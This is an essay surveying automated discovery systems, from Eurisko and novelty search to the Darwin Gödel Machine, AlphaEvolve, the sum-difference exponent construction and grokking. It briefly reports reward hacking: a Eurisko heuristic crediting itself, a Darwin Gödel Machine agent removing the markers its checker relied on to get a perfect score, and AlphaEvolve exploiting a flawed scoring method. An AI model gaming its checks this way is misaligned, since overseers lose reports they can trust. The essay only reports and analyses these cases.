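Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. When fleets beat each other in a circle, it treated this as a local maximum and tried a very different design. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with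 many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet of fast ships with no armour.

One of Eurisko's oddest designs came from an accident in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side and the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko made such a boat a standard part of the fleet, then searched for a ship that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea. So in 1981 a program could identify a by-product of a failure as worth keeping, at least when a simulator provided the result.

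Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. The discoveries were also loopholes in the game, which were clever but taught nobody anything about naval warfare. For example, damage to a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

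Eurisko was meant to overcome AM's stall, but it failed to do so in mathematics, the field where AM had stalled. In 500 hours it considered about a thousand new mathematical concepts and kept 200 as interesting. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics, such as looking for a fast way to compute an inverse operation before using it. Lenat reported "sadly" that none of the powerful heuristics was specific to set theory or number theory. He thought that great mathematicians had perhaps left too little to find there, or that the mathematical knowledge was still in too rigid a form.

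Once the heuristics could change everything, they could also change how Eurisko judged them. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Lenat had to put some of the code where the heuristics could not alter it. He had also hoped Eurisko would improve the code that controlled its overall operation, but every attempt produced bugs.

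Lenat advised choosing little-explored fields in which a program can run its own experiments. But he saw a limit in simulators, because a program experimenting in a simulator built on Newtonian physics might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. The same limit applies to the simulated worlds that Zahavy proposes for language models. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

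### Rewarding difference

Lenat kept trying to improve how his programs chose what to pursue. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on artificial evolution at the University of Central Florida, took the opposite approach in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of its progress towards a goal.

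They tested it on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary search altered the networks over many generations. In the ordinary version, a network scored well if its robot finished close to the exit. In novelty search, the program measured the average distance from each robot's finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, including an archive of past ones. A robot that finished somewhere new scored well even if it had moved away from the exit.

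Both methods solved the easier maze in every run, but novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary search about 56,000. The harder maze had a dead end close to the exit. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary search in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so choosing them by closeness to the exit was no better than chance on this maze.

The dead end is a local maximum because a robot that drives into it finishes near the exit, and any small change of route leaves the robot further away. Novelty search rewards finishing in the dead end only until a few robots have done so. After that, it favors robots that finish elsewhere, and the long way round happens to lead to the exit.

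In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extended this into a general argument about discovery. They argue that the stepping stones to a discovery, meaning the intermediate results that make it possible, rarely resemble the discovery itself. Early computers needed vacuum tubes, but the inventors of the vacuum tube were not trying to build a computer, and anyone choosing inventions by their similarity to a computer would have passed over it. They conclude that the best way to reach an ambitious goal is often to collect whatever is new and interesting, without aiming for the goal.

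Some of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley was not looking for a car when he bred a picture of one from another visitor's picture of an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. Brian Woolley and Stanley (2011) then used pictures that visitors had bred as targets for an automatic search, which scored each candidate by its similarity to the target. The search failed to reproduce the more complex pictures even after many thousands of generations.

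General relativity supports part of the stepping-stone argument. Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita developed the mathematics of curved spaces without aiming at a relativistic theory of gravity, and a search that kept only steps towards such a theory would have discarded their work. The argument explains well why the mathematics already existed when Einstein needed it. It explains much less about how he used it, because he had a definite aim for eight years and worked out what to repair from the faults he found in his theories.

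The argument is also based on successes seen in hindsight. The vacuum tube did not resemble a computer, but neither did thousands of inventions that led nowhere, so knowing that stepping stones look unlike the goal does not help anyone choose which dissimilar inventions to keep.

### Novelty in a large space

Lehman and Stanley ran into this difficulty. When they opened the outer wall of the hard maze, robots could score as novel by driving further into the empty space outside, and neither method succeeded in more than about 5% of runs. Much of the earlier success had depended on the walls, because in a closed maze a search that keeps reaching new places must eventually come near the exit.

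The trouble grows quickly with the number of ways candidates can differ. If the program describes a behaviour by two numbers and sorts each into 20 bands, there are 400 kinds of behaviour, and a search can try them all. With ten numbers there are about ten trillion kinds, and nearly all of them may be useless. A program that writes random mathematics can keep producing novelty in this sense forever. Eurisko's simulation of animal evolution is an early example of the problem. It made almost no progress with random mutations, but advanced quickly once heuristics linked changes that belong together, such as thicker fur and smaller ears.

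Someone also has to decide what counts as different. The maze experiments compared only where robots finished, so a robot that found a new route to an old finishing point got no credit for novelty. This measure suited the problem, because reaching the exit also depends only on where the robot finishes. Nobody knows the right measure for a scientific theory in advance. A measure based on numerical predictions would miss the difference between gravity as a force and gravity as curved spacetime wherever the two give nearly the same numbers. Novelty search can escape a misleading goal, but it is still limited to the representation its designers use to measure difference.

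Later methods again judged candidates by quality, but did not rank them all against one another. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides candidates into many types and keeps the best of each. A mediocre candidate of a rare type can therefore survive and lead to better ones later. The designers still choose the types.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can make larger changes that are still sensible. Eurisko's random edits usually broke long programs, whereas a model trained on a lot of code can often rewrite a page of it without breaking it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this ability to improve its own code. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not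 feasible for real software, so the new system tests its changes instead.

The system begins with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive, preferring agents that score well and those with few descendants. A language model reads records of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent still works and can edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

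After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that had no archive and always built on its latest agent, and another that never altered the part that makes the changes. Both fell well short of the full system on SWE-bench, and the version without an archive gained very little. Some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded that line of agents.

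This is good evidence that an archive helps a search get past local maxima, and that a program can now improve the kind of code that Eurisko failed to improve. But the improvements were small steps in the sense used here. The agents acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, a memory of previous attempts, and a way to produce several solutions and choose among them. Programmers already knew all of these techniques. The language model's weights and the procedure for choosing parents never changed.

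The runs were too short to show whether the gains would have levelled off. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. With fixed weights, there must be some limit to what better tools can add. Replacing the model soon achieved more than improving the tools had. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 88% on Polyglot for GPT-5, though the test conditions differed.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems they kept failing had tests that reject correct answers. The research organisation Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed. The comparison between versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine is still useful because they all used the same model and tasks, but a score of 50% is now weak evidence of programming ability.

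The system also had Eurisko's problem with self-awarded credit. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program needed to detect such claims.

### Extending the reach of a search

*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploration, which tests uncertain candidates that a search can already reach and assess, from discovery, which changes what the search can express or reach. The distinction applies to all these programs. In Eurisko, for example, testing a new spaceship made of existing parts is exploration, while adding a new kind of part to the program's descriptions could count as discovery.

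Their own system pairs a language model, which proposes and revises candidates, with a statistical model that learns from each measurement. The statistical model predicts how well an untested candidate will do and how uncertain that prediction is, and the system uses both to decide what to test next. This helps when tests are expensive, which they were not for AM or the maze robots. After 200 tests in antibody design, the average binding energy (lower is better) was 18.2% lower than with a language model that reflected on its earlier results. When the task was to optimise molecules for several properties at once, the combined measure of success was about 62% higher.

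These are gains in score, and a search can score higher without finding anything it couldn't reach before. Yu and colleagues also restrict their definition to problems that someone can set up as a search with an outside test of the candidates, which excludes cases where nobody can yet specify the search space, the objective or how to evaluate an answer. Einstein's problem in 1907 was partly of that kind, because physicists had not agreed on what a satisfactory answer had to achieve.

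## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the sum-difference problem

Many mathematical problems come with the outside test that Yu and colleagues require. If someone claims to have found a large set with a certain property, a computer can often check the claim in seconds, even if the set took years to find. Since 2023, researchers have used such checks to score programs written by a language model, keeping those that score well. This is evolutionary search, with the model changing programs as Eurisko's heuristics once changed Lisp code.

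### The loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch, an early system of this kind built at Google DeepMind. Its main test was the cap set problem, which concerns strings of n digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. With two digits there are nine strings, and the largest cap set has four. With eight digits there are 6,561 strings, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496.

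A person first writes two pieces of code, an evaluator and a skeleton. The evaluator runs a candidate program and returns a score, here the size of the cap set. The skeleton is the part of the program that stays fixed. Here it starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that does not complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gives every string the same priority.

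In each round, FunSearch picks two programs from its pool, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second, and the language model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, writes version 2. The evaluator runs the new program, and FunSearch discards it if it crashes or produces an invalid set. Otherwise the program enters the pool with its score. To keep the pool varied, FunSearch divides it into separate "islands". From time to time it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

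After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a program that produced a cap set of 512 strings. Because the result was a short program instead of a list of strings, Romera-Paredes and colleagues could simplify it by hand into an explicit description of the set.

The researchers learned more from a related problem, which concerns how fast the largest cap sets grow as the strings get longer. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. They, rather than FunSearch, then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, and the new search raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

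### AlphaEvolve and 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs the same loop with stronger models. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. One early task was to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) using as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied recursively.

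In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They report that it rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several, but they do not give an exact count. They add that conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

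For most problems, the evolving programs searched for the answer rather than constructing it directly. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates using little compute. The objects found were easy to check, although the winning programs were often hard to interpret.

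In a more ambitious "generalizer" mode, a program had to work for problems of every size, and the evaluator tested it on many sizes. In this mode, AlphaEvolve found a new general construction for Kakeya sets in a space with finitely many points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. Deep Think, a reasoning system, proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify. For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve produced surfaces so complicated that Deep Think could not easily analyse them. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and got a better result than AlphaEvolve had. Tao wrote up the Nikodym result in a separate paper.

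Users had to supply a statement of the problem, a starting program and the evaluator, and they could also give advice. Advice made a large difference in one problem about sequences of +1 and −1. For every step d, the running total of the entries at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on must stay between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 entries. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed. When a user suggested in the prompt that it try sequences in which the entry at position m × n is the product of those at m and n, it reached 380 in the same time, which is still only about a third of the maximum.

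Sometimes a much smaller hint was enough. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve got stuck while looking for small Nikodym sets. When the researchers told it that smaller ones existed, without saying how to build them, it immediately made progress and eventually matched the known bound.

AlphaEvolve also failed on problems with known answers. On one question about how far differences can outnumber sums, the best construction uses points in a space of many dimensions and gives a bound of 1.27. AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 within a few hours and did not find that construction. It also found no improvement on the problem of placing points in a square so that they don't form small triangles, and no counterexample to several conjectures. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had time to look for it, but is probably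 the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

### The search is only as good as its score

Programs stay in the pool because of their scores, so a flaw in the scoring misdirects the whole search. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for points close to a curve made of arches. They joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut across the arches, and it got a better score than a perfect answer would have. The researchers had to replace the straight lines with a bound that was always valid.

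A correct score can still be useless if it doesn't improve as answers get closer to a solution. In another problem, seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width must all touch one another. An evaluator that only counts contacts gives the same score to two cylinders that nearly touch and two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues measured the remaining distances instead, and AlphaEvolve found a nearly perfect arrangement in two hours. The argument for small steps depends on this kind of feedback on partial answers, which was available here because someone thought of a suitable measure.

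The amount of preparation depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours for a typical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) says that inventing a score for a new scientific question takes expertise and creativity. Its example is a formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical threads left over from the early universe. The score measured how closely each proposed formula agreed with a precise numerical calculation. This kind of score works when researchers can already calculate the answer numerically and lack only the formula.

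A search for examples can prove that a quantity gets at least as large as some value, but it can't prove that the quantity never gets larger. *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) studies a problem where AI search had improved the lower bound in the eighth decimal place, but the upper bound had stayed at 11/6 (about 1.8333) since 1999. Another researcher lowered it to 1.8273 in 2026. The paper's system then searched for certificates, which are pieces of a proof that a computer can check exactly, and reached 1.8263. Scored search could improve the upper bound once the candidates were parts of proofs instead of examples.

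### Do the gains level off?

Later systems have made the loop more efficient and improved its results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. SimpleTES, one of the strongest systems of 2026, is deliberately simple. As *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains, a single language model refines several lines of candidates in parallel, and each line keeps its own history. The user decides how to divide the budget between more lines, more rounds and more samples per round. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) added a method to SimpleTES that limits the information available when the model generates ideas and uses past experience to choose which ones to test. On five scientific tasks, the combination scored higher than SimpleTES alone and matched its final score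 with fewer tests.

More computation helps up to a point, and it helps more when used to explore more candidates in parallel than when used only to run the search longer. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with 20 parallel processes instead of 2, it beat an existing record sooner but needed more calls to the model in total. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Lin, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation when searching for equations that fit data. The number of candidates explored in parallel mattered most, and the best number generally rose as that amount increased.

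The best evidence on levelling off comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. The paper calls the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat". In a typical mathematical run, only six steps led from the starting program to the best one, which appeared about three quarters of the way through. Most of the other attempts contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines of code a system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during nearly every run.

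Pelleriti and colleagues also tested what the later rounds of mathematical runs had achieved. They took programs from the middle of a run and had a standard optimiser adjust only the numerical settings, using just 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the result was at least as good as the one at the end of the run, so much of the late progress was fine-tuning. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score than the average edit, but the systems spent most of their effort on settings and small refinements. These runs lasted a hundred rounds, whereas an AlphaEvolve experiment uses thousands of samples, so they cannot show where a much longer search would stop.

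### More sums than differences

A problem about sets of whole numbers allows a closer comparison between small gains and a new idea. For a finite set A, we can count the distinct sums of two members, including each number added to itself, and then count the distinct differences in the same way. There are usually more differences, because 3 + 7 equals 7 + 3 but 3 − 7 does not equal 7 − 3. Eight numbers give at most 57 differences but only 36 sums.

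The mathematician John Conway found an exception, {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}. Its sums lie between 0 and 28 and miss only 1, 20 and 27, so there are 26 of them. Its differences lie between −14 and 14 and miss 6, −6, 13 and −13, which leaves 25. *Many sets have more sums than differences* proves that, among all subsets of the numbers from 0 to n − 1, the share of such exceptions does not shrink to zero as n grows. The proof controls which numbers near the two ends belong to the set, so sums and differences are missing only near the ends of their ranges, and the set has only slightly more sums than differences.

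To measure how far the sums can pull ahead, mathematicians compare both counts with the size of the set. Write |A| for the number of members, |A + A| for the number of sums and |A − A| for the number of differences. The exponent is

C(A) = log(|A + A| / |A|) / log(|A − A| / |A|)

The exponent for Conway's set is log(26/8) / log(25/8), or about 1.034. An exponent of 2 would mean that a set with 10 times as many differences as members had 100 times as many sums as members. A classical theorem limits the exponent to at most 2, and the open question was how close to 2 it can get.

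An obvious way to build on Conway's set is to form all pairs (a, b) with both numbers from the set, and add or subtract the pairs one position at a time. The 8 × 8 = 64 pairs have 26 × 26 = 676 sums and 25 × 25 = 625 differences, so the sums now outnumber the differences by about 8%, up from 4%. Writing each pair as the single number a + 100b turns the pairs back into whole numbers without making any two sums or any two differences coincide. With strings of ten numbers instead of pairs, there are 48% more sums than differences, and with strings of a hundred there are about 50 times as many.

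The exponent, however, does not move. With strings of k numbers, it is

log((26/8)ᵏ) / log((25/8)ᵏ) = k log(26/8) / (k log(25/8)) ≈ 1.034

because the k cancels. Combining two different sets in this way gives an exponent somewhere between theirs, so no amount of multiplying known sets together can beat the best of them. Someone who watched only the ratio of sums to differences would see unlimited progress, although the construction had come no closer to 2.

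### Fifty years of small gains

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to work on this exponent. They started from a 1973 set of 17 numbers with an exponent of 1.060, gave no hints, and got 1.1219 from a set of 309 numbers. They thought more computing time or expert advice would probably improve the result. It beat the 1973 baseline but was not a record. Lin and Li (2026) point out in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* that Georgiev and colleagues had missed a better construction from 2013.

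The table follows the history that Lin and Li compiled.

| Year | Construction or search | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Conway's 8 numbers | 1.034 |
| 1973 | Freiman and Pigarev's 17 numbers | 1.060 |
| 2013 | Penman and Wells's family of sets | 1.126 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 1.122 |
| 2026 | SimpleTES | 1.144 |
| 2026 | SimpleTES, with further training of its model | 1.145 |
| 2026 | Hyra, scored search over listed sets | about 1.21 |
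| 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 and human guidance | 1.285 |
| 2026 | Lin and Li's family of sets | approaches 2 |

Other agents did no better than AlphaEvolve. Four that used GPT-5.4 reached between 1.079 and 1.121.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result on sums and differences concerns a different quantity, which is easy to confuse with this one. The problem asks how large A − B can be for two sets A and B while A + B stays within a fixed multiple of the size of A. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, soon raised it to 1.173050 by explicitly describing a set of more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ numbers, too many for any computer to list. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, then raised it to 1.173077.

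### The construction from Tencent

In July 2026 the Chinese company Tencent announced that Lin and Li, working with its research agent Hyra, had settled the question about a single set. They constructed a family of sets whose exponents come arbitrarily close to 2, though no set reaches 2 exactly.

The construction begins with the digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 on a clock with twelve hours, where counting starts again after 11. Every hour is a sum of two of these digits. For example, 3 is 1 + 2, and 1 is 4 + 9. But no two of them differ by 6, so the differences cover only 11 of the 12 hours.

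Now let Y be the set of all d-digit numbers in base 12 that use only these six digits, and let the numbers wrap around as on a clock, this time one with 12ᵈ positions. The sums of two members of Y still cover every position, but each extra digit multiplies the share of positions that are differences by about 0.969. The factor would be 11/12 if the digits did not affect one another, but borrowing from one digit to the next restores some of the missing differences. Lin and Li calculate the exact number of differences by keeping track of the possible borrowings. There are 11 differences for one digit and 127 for two, and each later count is 13 times the previous one minus 16 times the one before that. With 88 digits, fewer than 6% of the positions are differences. The share of positions that belong to Y is far smaller, since each digit halves it.

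On its own, Y is another example of repetition without progress. Its exponent on the clock is 1.14 with one digit and falls towards 1.05 as the number of digits grows.

The decisive step combines Y with a full copy of the clock. The new set sits in 25 rows, numbered from 0 to 24, each with 12⁸⁸ positions. Row 0 is full, rows 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 23 and 24 each contain a copy of Y, and the rest are empty. The eight copies contain so few positions that the whole set is barely larger than one full row. Lin and Li chose the nine occupied rows so that, if row numbers wrap around after 24, every number from 0 to 24 is the sum of two occupied row numbers and also the difference of two.

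The sums of any two members of the set fill all 25 rows. Adding the full row to any occupied row gives a full row, and so does adding two thin rows, because the sums of Y cover every position. For differences, the full row again fills the nine rows it can reach. The other 16 rows can come only from subtracting one thin row from another, so each is less than 6% full. Altogether, the differences fill the equivalent of about 9.9 rows. The set is about the size of one row, so its exponent on the clock is about log 25 / log 9.9, or 1.40.

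A larger grid brings the exponent closer to 2. With s² rows, only 2s − 1 need to be occupied. If Y has enough digits, the sums fill s² rows and the differences fill little more than 2s. The exponent is then close to log(s²) / log(2s), which approaches 2 as s grows. To move from the clock to ordinary whole numbers, Lin and Li place two copies of the set end to end. This multiplies the counts by small fixed factors, whose effect shrinks as s grows. For every positive even number K, they prove that one of their sets has an exponent greater than 2K/(K + 3). For K = 6 this bound is 1.33, already above every earlier result, and for K = 58 it is 1.90.

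Some of the parts were old. Freiman and Pigarev's 17 numbers from 1973 are the same six digits repeated three times, starting at 0, 12 and 24, with only the last number, 33, left out. AlphaEvolve's set also loosely resembles the new ones, since it consists of 271 consecutive numbers and 38 scattered ones. The new idea was to use a full row to make the set large and thin rows to supply nearly all the sums.

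### What Hyra did

Hyra, which runs on Tencent's open-weights model Hy3, first used the SimpleTES loop to search for sets from scratch. The evaluator counted the sums and differences of an explicit list of numbers, and over the run the best exponent rose from about 1.14 to 1.21. Lin and Li saw that the memory needed to list every member limited the size of the sets. They therefore let agents propose constructions in ordinary language, with supporting arguments. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the proposals. After about 24 hours, Hyra had produced the construction behind the theorem.

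Lin and Li used the language model's assessments only to guide the search, not as proof. They checked the construction and the argument themselves, corrected the exposition and wrote the published version by hand. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The Lean proof uses a variant of the construction with twelve digits in base 39, according to its notes, which are also titled *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*. Sums of these digits run from 0 to 38, so adding them never produces a carry, which makes the proof easier to check. The proof confirms that the best exponent is 2 and that no set attains it. It relies on running compiled code for three small facts about the digits, so accepting it means trusting more software than Lean's core checker. The Lean proof doesn't cover the base 12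 version, so readers have to rely on the written proof for that, which is only a few pages long.

### Why the score could not see the idea

The set for K = 6 has about 10¹⁹⁰ members, so no evaluator that lists them could score it. A smaller version of the same design would fit in memory, but Lin and Li's exact counts show that it would have scored badly. With 25 rows and six digits, the set has 3.4 million members and an exponent of only 1.05 on the clock, well below what AlphaEvolve got from 309 numbers. Each further digit raises the exponent very slightly and makes the set about twelve times larger. The exponent passes SimpleTES's 1.145 only at 22 digits, when the set has more than 10²³ members. Moving to ordinary whole numbers would require even more digits.

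A search that scored listed sets would therefore have discarded the right design, even if a model had proposed it early. The argument for small steps is weakest in cases like this, where partial versions of the idea look worse than the alternatives at every size the evaluator can handle. More rounds of the same search might have raised 1.21 a little, but would not have made the right design look promising.

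A reader can follow a verbal argument for why the thin rows help without counting anything. The judge could therefore reward a construction far too large to list, and might also have rewarded an incomplete one that had the right mechanism. Two people, Lin and Li, changed the representation for the whole search from lists to described constructions, after noticing what was limiting the old search. A score could perhaps have worked too if the evaluator had calculated the number of differences by formula, as in the proof, but whoever wrote that evaluator would already have needed to suspect that sets built from digits were the right place to look.

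The result therefore counts against repetition within fixed terms, but not against iteration in general. Hyra was still running a loop of proposals and judgements when it produced the construction, and the new terms let it express the idea and get credit for it. It is unclear how much the repetition contributed, because Lin and Li do not report how many proposals Hyra made, whether the final one grew out of earlier attempts or appeared all at once, or what Hy3 could have done in a single try. One reader reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro could also find the construction, with a slightly different argument, but the result was already public by then.

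Whether the construction is a conceptual insight depends on how strictly one applies the term. It meets Wyeth's proposed test by settling an open question that nobody had invented for the test. It also provides more than a number, since anyone who follows the picture of full and thin rows can see why the sums outnumber the differences. But digit sets, grids of remainders and collections whose sums cover everything were familiar tools in this part of mathematics, and the question itself stayed the same. The construction fits Georgiev and colleagues' description of a new combination of standard ideas, although AlphaEvolve's score-guided search had not found it.

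## What training by small adjustments builds into a model

In most of these program searches, the language model's weights stayed fixed while the programs it wrote changed. Training changes the weights through a very long series of small adjustments, and nobody specifies which concepts the model should use. If those adjustments can lead to a new way of representing a problem, then small steps can produce a representation change, at least inside a network.

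### From memorised sums to rotations

The best-understood case is a tiny network that learned modular addition, in which counting returns to zero after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported grokking, in which small networks trained on tasks like this first memorise their examples and then, long afterwards, quite suddenly start to answer new ones correctly.

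Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They used a clock with 113 positions and a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind language models. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

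A memorised table of answers can't do this. Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating around it. On the simplest such circle, each unit is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.186 degrees. The angles for 100 and 50 are 318.6 and 159.3 degrees, which add up to 477.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. That is the angle for 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113.

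The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 100 and 50, this gives 0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354, or about −0.47, the cosine of the angle for 37. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. This cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

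On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the two answers nearest it score 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles, and one unit is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle, depending on the circle. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59.

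The evidence for this account is strong. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. Replacing the network's final scores with the values from the rotation formula also reduced its error on unseen pairs.

This is a representation change by the definition used here. The network came to represent arbitrary symbols as points on circles, and in that representation the same rule gives the answers to both training pairs and unseen pairs. Nobody had given the network any trigonometry. The method was new only to the network, since mathematicians have long described addition on a clock as rotation.

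### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

To find out when the method appeared, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at different points in training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. Both measures changed continuously before the jump in accuracy. The researchers divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs. The rotation method then forms gradually, while accuracy on new pairs stays low. In the third phase, weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, removes the memorised answers.

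The jump comes in the third phase, after the network has learned the method. The follow-up study *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that until then, noise from the memorised answers badly hampers the general method. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok.

So a score can stay flat while a new representation forms. After 5,000 passes, this network's accuracy on new pairs gave little reason to continue training. But the training program never used that accuracy. It was set up to reduce the error on the training pairs and the size of the weights, and each strengthening of the rotation method probably reduced one or the other. If so, partial versions of the method were already useful, which is when small steps work best.

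The result also bears on Zahavy's argument that Newton's theory left a learning system almost no error to reduce. Once the network had memorised its training pairs, it also had almost no error left, but its representation still changed. This happened because training also favoured small weights, and a single method for all pairs can work with smaller weights than thousands of separate answers. This crude preference for economy was enough here, but the task had one exact rule, and the training pairs covered nearly a third of all possible cases. Physicists in 1907 had no such guarantee that a simpler rule existed.

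### What later work has changed

Later studies found that the rotation method is common but not inevitable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. Simpler networks, without the transformer's attention mechanism, used every available frequency instead of a handful. Theorists have proved that a solution of this kind maximises the margin (the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one), which is one reason training might favour it.

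How suddenly a model generalises depends on the task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that the delayed jump became weaker as the sums grew from two numbers to five. The effect also occurs outside transformers that read symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model that received the numbers as pictures also generalised late and used trigonometric identities.

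Networks also learn multiplication on a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use exponents to turn it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Researchers had previously concluded that the method must be quite different from the one for addition, because they analysed these networks in the same way as the addition networks and found a dense mixture of all frequencies. The paper shows that this mixture came from the analysis.

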